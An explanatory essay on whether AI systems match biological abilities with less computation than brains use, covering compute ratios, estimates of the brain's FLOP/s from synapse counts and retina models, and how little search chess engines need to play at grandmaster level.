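# Has AI matched biological abilities with far less computation than biology uses?

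## What it means to match an ability with less computation

Machines now play chess, transcribe speech, classify images, walk and predict the structure of proteins at or near the level of living things, and some do so on modest hardware. Researchers who study the future of AI compare the computation these machines use with what brains and cells appear to use for the same abilities, to see whether machines consistently need less. If they do, a computer much less powerful than a human brain might be enough to run a human-level AI, and only the software would be missing.

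The comparison comes from forecasting. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of machine intelligence, put much emphasis on the date when available computers would equal the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, repeats the basic objection that hardware is useless without the right software, which may be very hard to create. But hardware keeps accumulating in the meantime, which could lead to a hardware overhang, where the world has far more computing power than the best possible software for some ability would need. Whoever then found the software could immediately run a great many copies of it. Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, might then be sudden. A large gap between the computation biology uses and the computation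 AI needs would make this more plausible if it held across many abilities, but not much more plausible if it held only for a few convenient tasks.

### Operations, neurons and spikes

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that a computer stores in a format like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures how much a computer does per second. The V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 1e14 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by fourteen zeros). An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. Computers also need memory and fast connections to keep their arithmetic units busy, so a given number of FLOP/s is enough for a task only when those other resources are in place.

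The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A typical neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites and sends its own along a single fibre, the axon. When the voltage across the cell's membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse called a spike runs down the axon to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. The spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving cell's voltage, which makes that cell more or less likely to spike. Synapses differ in strength, and their strengths change with experience.

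Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so a figure in FLOP/s for a brain is the amount of arithmetic per second a computer would need to turn the same inputs into the same outputs. In the simplest models, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes about one FLOP, which adds the synapse's strength to the receiving cell's running total. Neuroscientists disagree about how much more detail a model needs.

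In machine learning, the computation used to train a system is distinct from the computation the system uses each time it performs its task. Its makers train it once, beforehand, mostly by running it over and over on examples and adjusting it. Training usually takes far more computation than performing the task once. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 1e10 FLOP to label a picture and took about a billion times that to train.

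### The compute ratio

The whole comparison comes down to one fraction:

compute ratio = estimated biological computation ÷ machine computation

Both quantities refer to the same task at the same standard. A ratio above 1 means that the machine uses less computation. The denominator is usually easier to determine, since an engineer can count the operations in a program. The numerator is the product of three estimates: the FLOP/s of the whole brain, the share of the brain at work on the task, and the number of seconds the task takes. Eleni Shor, posting as guicost, made such an estimate for honeybees in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*. Shor counted a third of the bee's brain, because the regions most responsible for visual processing and learning make up about that much of it. Shor also assumed that a bee needs five seconds to classify an image, a choice the post calls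 somewhat arbitrary. For the human brain, Carlsmith considers 1e15 FLOP/s a reasonable central estimate and 1e13 to 1e17 a plausible range, based on the evidence.

The fraction is informative only if the AI and the biological system perform the same task to the same standard, and both numbers include the same kinds of computation.

### The same task

Multiplication shows how much the choice of task matters. A 32-bit number can be as large as about 4.2 billion, and a computer multiplies two of them in one operation. A person doing it mentally has to keep track of ten-digit numbers and a hundred small products. Even if this took only one minute, a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform 6e16 FLOP in that time. The compute ratio is therefore 6e16 (6e14 to 6e18 across the plausible range of brain FLOP/s). If only a hundredth of the brain takes part, the ratio is still 6e14 (6e12 to 6e16).

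These huge numbers are almost no guide to what a brain can do. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo explains in Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018) why brains are so bad at this sort of work. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and most quantities in the nervous system, such as a firing rate, are precise to one part in a hundred at best, compared with one part in 4.2 billion for a 32-bit number. Long calculations run in sequence, and errors grow from step to step, so they require speed and precision that single neurons lack. The brain's strength is that enormous numbers of neurons work at the same time, each connected to about a thousand others. Averaging a hundred noisy neurons also gives a signal about ten times as precise as any one of them. Together, these let a professional tennis player follow a 160-mile-an-hour serve, move to the right spot and hit the ball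 back within a few hundred milliseconds.

Carlsmith suggests that recognising objects such as food and predators is a fairer test of the brain's computational potential than multiplying large numbers, which evolution did not shape it to do. But guicost argues that if natural selection favoured a skill, it may have built relevant knowledge into the animal's brain, and experimenters cannot control for that knowledge the way developers control a machine's training data. On the other hand, guicost sees no reason to expect the brain to be efficient at a skill that natural selection did not favour. Shor chose a compromise, sorting unfamiliar pictures of flowers, plant stems and landscapes from very few examples, and conceded that the theoretical case for it was not very strong.

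The opposite difficulty is that an animal's ability can rarely be isolated as a single task for a machine. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that a person is a self-contained system that works in real time on a wide range of tasks. Engineers can usually build a machine for one task without meeting any of those demands. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of software that detects pedestrians. Nobody expects the software to know what nearby street signs say, but human drivers cannot separate a pedestrian's appearance from everything else they know.

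Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the bee comparison because a model trained for one task should be more efficient than an animal that evolved to do many. Bees also use their eyes to judge depth and detect movement. Shah added that a bee might recognise the right image 90% of the time but fly to it only 60% of the time, because it sometimes wants to do something else.

Anatomy does not isolate the task either. In mice, the same neurons in the primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, represent both what the animal sees and how it is moving. Carlsmith likens the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. It is not clear that this question has an answer, even one as cautious as "at least a millionth". Anyone computing a ratio must therefore either count the entire brain's computation toward one task, which inflates the ratio in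 the machine's favour, or guess what share of it to put in the numerator.

### The same standard

*Just aware enough* (2026) uses a definition by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One good test result is not enough to establish an ability, because it can come from luck, memorisation or a flaw in the test.

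*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which a high score was misleading. The researchers trained an image network to tell whether a drawing full of distracting lines contained a closed outline. The network was right 99.95% of the time, against about 88% for people. When the researchers changed the drawings without retraining the network, it could still handle curved outlines and extra clutter, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or colour. People who saw white lines instead of black ones still scored about 90%. A different network that could use only patches 33 pixels across reached nearly 90% on the original test, because short lines with loose ends were enough to identify many of the open outlines. A compute ratio based on that original test would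 strongly favour the machine, but it would measure the computation needed for something much narrower than the human ability to see a closed shape.

Unequal conditions can also put the machine at a disadvantage. In another of their case studies, Funke and colleagues found that a previously reported difference in object recognition disappeared when they tested humans and machines under more comparable conditions. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains the general problem with a distinction from linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does on a given occasion, under limits that may be unrelated to its knowledge. For example, human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze, while an image classifier may receive a picture that is equally sharp throughout. The classifier, however, often has to choose from a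 fixed list of labels. Firestone proposes placing human limits on the machine, placing machine limits on the people, or fitting the task to each.

"Human level" depends on which people are tested and under what conditions. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on a set of visual reasoning puzzles, describes its averages as what a paid worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk will typically do at a given rate of pay. Different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample might have given different averages. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of a bias called anthropofabulation, in which researchers compare machines with an inflated view of human competence.

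The standard for matching an ability affects how much computation the AI needs, which is the denominator of the ratio. Carlsmith started from a compact image classifier and considered that fully human-level recognition might take 10, 100 or 1,000 times its computation, to allow for higher-resolution images and for pictures unlike those in its training. By Carlsmith's own account, the largest factor was close to invented. Within those guesses, the choice of standard alone can change the ratio by a factor of 100.

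### The same costs

The computation a trained network uses to perform a task should be compared with the computation a brain uses to perform it. The computation used to train the network should be compared with whatever computation biology used to produce the skill, which includes the individual's learning and perhaps the evolution of the species. Comparing training on one side with performance on the other can produce almost any answer. An adult in an experiment has a lifetime of visual experience, as Funke and colleagues note, while the machine has usually learned only from examples of the task.

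Even comparing only the computation each system uses while running is inexact. Brains go on learning while they work, and brain estimates normally include some computation for that. The connections of a typical image classifier stay fixed once training ends, so the ratio of brain to machine computation includes learning only on the brain's side. The usual brain estimates also count an operation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, whereas the standard count for a network includes every multiplication by zero. Carlsmith cites a chip maker's claim that between 50% and 98% of a network's multiplications are wasted in this way on ordinary hardware. If that is right, leaving them out would cut the machine's figure by a factor of between 2 and 50 and raise the ratio by the same factor. In tasks such as walking, the body of the person or robot also does some of the work, and the ratio should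 cover only the part that the brain or computer does.

### Three meanings of a brain's computation

Writers who mention "the computation of the brain" may mean the computation the brain physically does, the computation needed to simulate it, or the least computation that would do its job. These amounts can differ enormously.

There is no natural way to count the brain's physical activity in FLOP. One could count spikes arriving at synapses, or the opening and closing of ion channels, which happens far more often. Both totals would be correct, but an engineer couldn't use either to decide what computer to buy.

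The computation a simulation needs depends on its level of detail. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that simulating a brain as a network of spiking neurons takes 1e18 FLOP/s, while a model detailed enough to include the cells' metabolism takes 1e25. A V100 chip performs at most 1e14 FLOP/s, but simulating every transistor in it would take many more, even though engineers fully understand how it works. That larger number would greatly overstate the chip's power, and the computation needed for a very detailed brain simulation could overstate the brain's in the same way.

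Carlsmith compares estimating the least computation a task needs to planning a brick bridge over a river after studying only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the builder still doesn't know how many fewer would do. Similarly, an estimate of the brain's computation, if sound, gives an amount that is enough for the tasks the brain performs. The minimum could be far lower for some tasks and close to the brain's own figure for others. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of the brain's resources.

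The numerator of a compute ratio is normally the compute needed for a simulation just detailed enough to reproduce the brain's performance. The denominator is the compute a particular machine uses, which is an upper bound on the minimum the task requires. A ratio of 1,000 means that a machine can do the task with a thousandth of the compute needed to imitate the brain. It does not mean that 999 of every 1,000 spikes were wasted, since those spikes may have served other purposes or provided robustness that the test didn't measure. Small ratios call for particular caution because the plausible range for the human brain extends to a factor of 100 below the central estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. At 1e13 FLOP/s, a ratio that was below 100 falls below 1, which means the machine uses more compute than the brain.

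## How the computation done by a brain is estimated

Researchers infer a brain's FLOP/s because no instrument can measure it. A mechanistic estimate builds the figure up from counts of neurons, synapses and spikes. A functional estimate takes the computation used by a machine that does the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s and the range of 1e13 to 1e17 come mainly from Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. The published estimates listed by AI Impacts span a much wider range, from 1e12 to 1e28 FLOP/s.

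### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith starts from the idea that events inside a cell affect the brain's performance only if they change the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signals could leave out most of the chemistry behind them. Since most of the signalling that neuroscientists study passes through synapses, he estimates how many spikes arrive at synapses each second and how much arithmetic a program would need for each one.

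Most counts put the number of synapses between 1e14 and 1e15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. The average firing rate is harder to pin down. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computation used an average that high. But spikes are expensive. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. His estimate for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was only 0.16. Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards active cells and miss large numbers of neurons that rarely fire. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second:

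1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals per second

The low estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse, because the simplest models do a single addition per arrival. That addition may not need the 32-bit precision of a standard FLOP. Studies suggest that synapse strengths carry only a few bits of information, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

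At the high end, each arrival takes 100 FLOP. The receiving cell's voltage responds over about 20 milliseconds, because the channels that a spike opens take time to close. Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of the brain's computation allows 40 FLOP for this response. The other 60 or so allow for whatever else the simple model misses, such as the randomness with which synapses release their chemicals. Multiplying 1e13 to 1e15 arrivals per second by 1 to 100 FLOP each gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

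Carlsmith acknowledges that the result of this calculation depends heavily on counting only the synapses where a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps and one FLOP per update, that alone would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s. He leaves these updates out because a synapse whose strength isn't changing has nothing to compute between spikes.

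### Deciding when to fire

Each neuron also turns its inputs into spikes of its own. Simulating this step can take as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though the brain has at least 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. A typical program checks at every time step, perhaps 1,000 times a second, whether each neuron fires, while the average synapse receives one spike a second or less.

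How much computation a check takes depends on the model of the neuron. A ReLU, the standard unit in many artificial neural networks, adds up its inputs, then returns the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many firing patterns of real neurons, such as the way some cells fire more slowly as a steady input continues. The Hodgkin–Huxley model has equations for the currents through different kinds of ion channel. The version used here treats the whole cell as a single compartment and ignores its branching shape.

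| Model of the neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 |

Carlsmith considers Izhikevich's model a decent default and thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is probably more than the brain's tasks require. In experiments he reviews, simple models predicted between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. But the experimenters kept these neurons in a dish and injected current directly into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the dendrites. No one knows how accurate a prediction has to be, either. If only a neuron's average firing rate matters to the rest of the brain, and not the timing of each spike, a much cruder model will do.

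### Learning and the total

An estimate of the brain's computation also has to include learning. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it take roughly 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Engineers train most neural networks by tracing errors backwards through the network, which takes roughly twice the computation of running the network alone. Other changes in the brain are too rare to add much. In adult mice, for example, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith's estimate for learning ranges from less than 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, which again comes to at most 1e17 FLOP/s.

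He adds no computation for other kinds of signalling. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and probably affect some tasks, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Some neurons also exchange current directly through pores in their membranes. He leaves such mechanisms out mostly because computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary, though he concedes that this could be due to the limits of their instruments.

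The budgets for synapses, firing decisions and learning each run from about 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Their sum would be 3e13 to 3e17, but Carlsmith rounds it down to the same range because he thinks the extra precision would be misleading. The three budgets don't independently confirm the range, because he started from one FLOP per spike, noticed that a margin of 10 to 100 times would cover various complications, and chose the low and high ends accordingly. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

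### The case for far more

The strongest reason to doubt the range is that dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. They have their own ion channels and can produce local spikes, so two inputs that arrive close together on a branch can have a much larger effect than the same two inputs far apart.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered a reason to expect the extra computation to be small. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A program that adds them up and applies one threshold-like operation, at 10 FLOP, needs 1,010 FLOP. If it instead divides the inputs among ten branches, applies such an operation to each branch and then combines the results, it needs 1,120. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, which limits the extra computation. But this argument assumes that the program already processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's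 estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens about once a millisecond for 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second. Updating 100 branches every millisecond would then take about 1,000 FLOP for each FLOP used at a synapse.

David Beniaguev and colleagues measured the complexity of a neuron more directly. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron and trained artificial neural networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculates that this network performs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2e10 FLOP/s. For 1e11 neurons the total is 2e21 FLOP/s, about two million times his central estimate. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which are synaptic receptors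 whose response depends on the receiving cell's voltage. When the researchers removed the currents through these receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

The result depends on what the network has to predict. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of dendrite research, notes that Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues imitated a pyramidal neuron in 2003 with a network of just two layers. However, that network had to predict only the neuron's average firing rate.

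Even if the timing of every spike matters, a network that imitates a neuron may be far larger than it needs to be. Beniaguev's group described the size of its network as an upper bound and published its data so that others could look for something smaller. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) presents a smaller model, with about 20 internal memories that fade at different speeds and a small network that updates them as inputs arrive. It predicted spikes as accurately as the earlier network, using about 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of some 10 million. A version that first summed neighbouring inputs, as a stretch of dendrite might, needed about 8,000.

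If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, simulating 1e11 neurons takes about 1e19 FLOP/s with the 53,000-parameter model and about 1.6e18 with the smaller one. Better design therefore reduced the computation needed to imitate the same cell by a factor of about 200 in the first model and more than 1,000 in the second. This suggests that much of the original 2e21 came from a poor choice of network rather than the neuron's complexity. But the lower estimate is still more than ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

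Much simpler models also failed this test. Spieler and colleagues scored each model by how reliably it gave higher spike probabilities to milliseconds with a spike than to those without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A good imitation had to score at least 0.991. A standard integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs with a slow leak and fires at a threshold, scored 0.91. So this broad class of model does fairly well when current goes straight into the cell body, but much worse when inputs arrive through dendrites.

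These experiments are all limited in that the networks imitated a simulated neuron, not a living one. Spieler and colleagues also point out that no neuron has to reproduce another neuron's output. The smaller of their two models benefits from information about which inputs lie next to each other, and it performed worse when they scrambled the order. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes another network that reproduces the NMDA effect, which was also trained on a detailed simulation.

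Human neurons may be harder to imitate than those of other animals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, reports that a modelled human neuron from the upper layers of the cortex could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once in its dendrites, compared with 14 in a rat's. But a network may be able to replace complicated neurons with a larger number of simple ones. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) describes networks in which the number of neurons trades off against the complexity of each, even when the total FLOP per step stays fixed. If brains face a similar trade-off, dendrites do useful computation that a machine could do in another way.

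The difficulty of predicting a neuron's behaviour also doesn't prove that the neuron is a powerful computer. Carlsmith observes that forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but nobody can run a supercomputer's programs on a hurricane. Beniaguev's group proposed a more convincing test, teaching a single living neuron a task their network could do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this.

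Landauer's principle gives a rough upper limit, because it sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must give off whenever it erases a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7e21 ordinary FLOP/s, or 1e21 with 8-bit numbers. The limit is uncertain, because the brain may not erase bits in the way that a FLOP does. Still, most of the experts who discussed it with Carlsmith expected the true requirement to be well below it, while scaling up the network from Beniaguev's group gives an estimate close to it.

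If the brain performs 1e18 or 1e19 FLOP/s, every compute ratio based on 1e15 understates the machines' advantage by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The bigger risk to the claim that machines use less computation than brains is therefore that 1e15 is too high.

### The case for far less

The mechanistic method gives far too high an estimate when applied to a computer, which is one reason to think its estimate for the brain is also too high. The V100 chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one FLOP per transistor per tick, by analogy with one FLOP per spike, and conclude that it performs 2e19 FLOP/s. That is 200,000 times the 1e14 FLOP/s it actually delivers.

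Hobbyists ran into a similar problem when they simulated the 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about 1 million cycles a second. Their simulation ran at about 1,000, on a computer with a clock about 1,000 times as fast as the original's. Simulating the chip in this detail therefore took about a million of the computer's clock cycles for each cycle of the chip.

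Neither factor applies to the brain, since a synapse isn't a transistor, but the examples show how large the error can be when an engineer counts parts without knowing which ones matter. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could identify the parts that matter. They applied the methods to a simulated 6502, where they could observe and alter every part, and found interesting patterns but no meaningful account of how the chip processes information.

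In a few animals, researchers understand a circuit well enough to see how a program might do the same job with less computation. Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. The electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body is intricate, but the neuron seems to take logarithms, multiply and add, which a program could do directly. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that move the stomach. Simulations of this circuit with very different synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm, so a program would not have to copy the exact values found in any particular animal.

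Larger networks may contain a lot of repetition too. One study suggested that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten independent dimensions. Much of this repetition may only average out the neurons' errors, which a digital computer wouldn't need to do. Carlsmith wrote that this possibility would be his first choice for further investigation, and that it could make the true figure much smaller. He expects leaving out whole regions of the brain to reduce the figure less. The cerebellum contains about 80% of the brain's neurons, and a very small number of people live without one, some reportedly with only mild effects on their intelligence. But it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's mass, and tasks that need fine control of movement may depend on it.

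Carlsmith finds the arguments for a smaller figure stronger than those for a larger one. The obvious test would be to build a complete simulation of a simple nervous system and remove details until it stopped working. The best candidate is *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists had mapped by 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions, and a lack of computing power did not seem to be the main reason. The level of detail needed to simulate the human brain is even less certain.

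### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method avoids this problem by ignoring how the brain works inside. If a program does the same job as a piece of brain, the amount of computation the program uses is enough for that job. Hans Moravec based the best-known estimate of this kind on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina is convenient because researchers can measure both its input, which is light, and its output, which is the spikes in the optic nerve.

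Moravec treated the retina as a device that detects edges and motion. In his experience with robot vision, each such detection took about 100 calculations. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each the axon of a ganglion cell, the type of cell that sends the retina's results to the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports on its own patch of the scene ten times a second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images:

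1e6 cells × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 1e9 calculations per second

He then multiplied by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina, and arrived at 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both steps are open to dispute. Neuroscientists have found that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to enormous changes in brightness. Anders Sandberg objected to basing the multiplier on volume, because the retina and the brain differ in structure, and preferred to count neurons. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Depending on the multiplier, his estimate of 1e9 for the retina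 implies 1e12 to 1e15 for the whole brain.

More recent models of the retina are neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells. Carlsmith worked out the cost of two of them:

- A network by Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicts how a salamander's retina responds to natural images. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the real responses, when repeated responses of the same retina reached about 0.8. It uses about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e13 for a million cells.
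- A network by Eleanor Batty and colleagues does the same for a primate's retina and captures about 80% of the variation that a model could hope to explain. It uses about 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, or 1e14 for a million cells.

These totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's. With the same range of multipliers, they imply 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

Moravec's program was meant to extract useful information from a scene, whereas the neural networks had to reproduce the spikes of particular cells, so the 10,000-fold difference between them doesn't mean that his estimate was wrong by that factor. The networks' computation per cell also depends heavily on details that have little to do with the retina, such as how many cells are modeled together. Most of the salamander network's arithmetic is in its first layer, which all the cells share. Carlsmith's figure of 1e7 FLOP/s per cell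 assumes that 2,500 cells share that layer. In a typical experiment with 5 to 15 cells, the figure is closer to 2e9 FLOP/s per cell. Carlsmith therefore treats these models as only weak evidence for a larger brain estimate. He gives slightly more weight to estimates from image classifiers and the visual cortex, which mostly fall within his mechanistic range.

### Why a functional estimate cannot prove a gap

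A functional estimate answers the question of how much computation would be enough to replace a brain, if the rest of the brain's work is about as cheap to automate as the part that a machine already does. But it can't also serve as the numerator of a compute ratio for the same machine. The estimate comes from dividing the machine's computation by the share of the brain that does the same job:

whole-brain estimate = machine computation ÷ share of the brain

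The compute ratio for that job is the whole-brain estimate multiplied by the same share and divided by the machine's computation. The terms cancel, so the ratio is exactly 1.

Moravec estimates that the brain does 1e14 calculations per second. The retina is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the brain, so its share is 1e9, the same number his program uses. If a programmer found a way to detect edges and motion with a hundredth of the calculations, the brain estimate would fall to 1e12 and the retina's share to 1e7, so the ratio of the program's computation to the retina's would still be 1. Better software could therefore never show that the machine was more efficient than the retina, because any saving in the program would lower the retina estimate by the same factor.

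The problem is easier to miss when the brain estimate is based on one machine and then compared with another. The salamander network's 1e13 FLOP/s is 10,000 times the 1e9 of Moravec's program, but both numbers measure the computation used by software, so the ratio shows only that one program uses less than another that does a more demanding job. Similarly, Eric Drexler estimated in 2019 that Google's translation system needed 1e11 FLOP/s and did the work of 1% of the brain, which implies 1e13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Someone who used that figure to judge a chess program would be comparing it with a translation program, adjusted by guesses about the shares of the brain used for translation and for chess.

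A ratio can therefore show a gap only if the brain estimate in its numerator doesn't depend on how much computation machines use. Counts of synapses and spikes don't depend on this, which is the main reason to prefer the mechanistic estimate even though it spans four orders of magnitude. But the estimate isn't completely independent of AI, because Carlsmith defends simple models of the neuron partly by pointing out that artificial networks built from even simpler units can do impressive things. To the extent that this argument lowers the brain estimate, it also lowers the ratio and biases the comparison against finding a gap.

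## Chess: a skill brains did not evolve for

Chess is far too recent for natural selection to have shaped the brain for it, and programs now beat every human player. Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500, and the best human players reach about 2850. Ratings from separate groups of players, such as people and programs, are only loosely comparable.

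### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in a six-game match. Most of its power came from 480 chips that could do nothing but play chess. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, gives its sustained speed as 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to process each position. At tournament pace, about three minutes a move, this comes to:

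2e8 positions per second × 40,000 instructions × 180 seconds = 1.4e15 instructions per move

Most of these instructions would handle whole numbers, so they aren't strictly FLOP. The error from counting each as one FLOP is much smaller than the uncertainty about the brain.

In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) for chess, a bit less than half of Hsu's figure, and at only a thousand MIPS for anything else. Three million MIPS was about 3% of what he estimated for the human brain, an estimate he had scaled up from the retina. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with 3% efficiency, and concluded that the match supported the brain estimate. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency, and a brain estimate ten times as high would have fitted the match just as well with an efficiency of 0.3%.

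### How little a modern engine needs

The strongest chess program, or engine, is Stockfish, which anyone can download free. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* gives its rating as 3652 on an April 2026 list of computer ratings. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second, but its developers say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end machines. Stockfish 19, also released in 2026, gained up to 44 more points. Newer versions also need less time for the same quality of play. Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14.

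Testers measure how little computation a chess engine needs by limiting the number of positions it may examine before each move. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* describes more than 110,000 games played under such limits. Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 positions a move to beat an older engine rated 2830, about the level of the best human players. It needed fewer than 1,000 to reach the level of a good club player. Deep Blue examined nearly 40 billion positions a move, or 400,000 times as many as Stockfish needed to play at about the same level.

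No people played in this test, and the older engine's rating came from a list calibrated against human players about twenty years earlier. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman described a more direct test in a 2020 forum discussion. An engine called Komodo played four games against grandmaster Sergei Erenburg, whose rating was a little under 2600. Erenburg had 90 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. Komodo had three minutes plus one second, ran on a single laptop core and always played Black, which moves second. Komodo won 3.5 to 0.5. Kaufman estimated that its search was equivalent to 60,000 positions a second at Erenburg's pace, or about 10 million in three minutes, and that it had performed above 2900. Four games are too few to establish a rating, but the result makes 10 million positions a fairly cautious estimate of the search needed to play at world-champion level.

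Other estimates from the discussion lie in between. In *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Laskos and Kaufman, 2020), Kai Laskos estimated Stockfish 11's rating at 2700 or more with 900,000 positions a move. Alayan, who began the discussion, limited the same version to 120,000 positions a move, and it scored 54.5% over 200 games against an engine that was rated 2861 on a computer list and had about ten seconds a move. Programs in the 1970s and 1980s searched a few thousand positions a second without reaching grandmaster level, so one participant doubted that this speed could trouble a grandmaster. But those programs were much worse at choosing and judging positions.

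Chess programs can also run with little memory. In late 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, and Google opened a contest for programs that play well on limited hardware. The forum discussion *FIDE & Google Efficient Chess AI Challenge* (Pope, 2024) lists the limits as one processor core, 5 megabytes of memory and 64 kilobytes for the program. The chess programmer H. G. Muller thought these limits generous enough for even Stockfish to enter, if it was compressed and its neural network removed.

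### Skipping positions and judging them cheaply

An engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on. At some depth it stops and scores each position. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each extra move of depth multiplies the number of positions by about 30.

A method called alpha-beta pruning avoids most of this work. Suppose the engine has found a move that keeps the game level, then considers another that lets the opponent capture its queen for nothing. Once it sees the capture, it can reject the move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the engine examines the best moves first, the number of positions it must search falls to roughly the square root of the full number. Deep Blue's search of 40 billion positions could therefore give the same result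 as a full search of more than 1e21. Pruning would save nothing if the engine examined the worst moves first, so much of its skill lies in guessing which moves to examine first.

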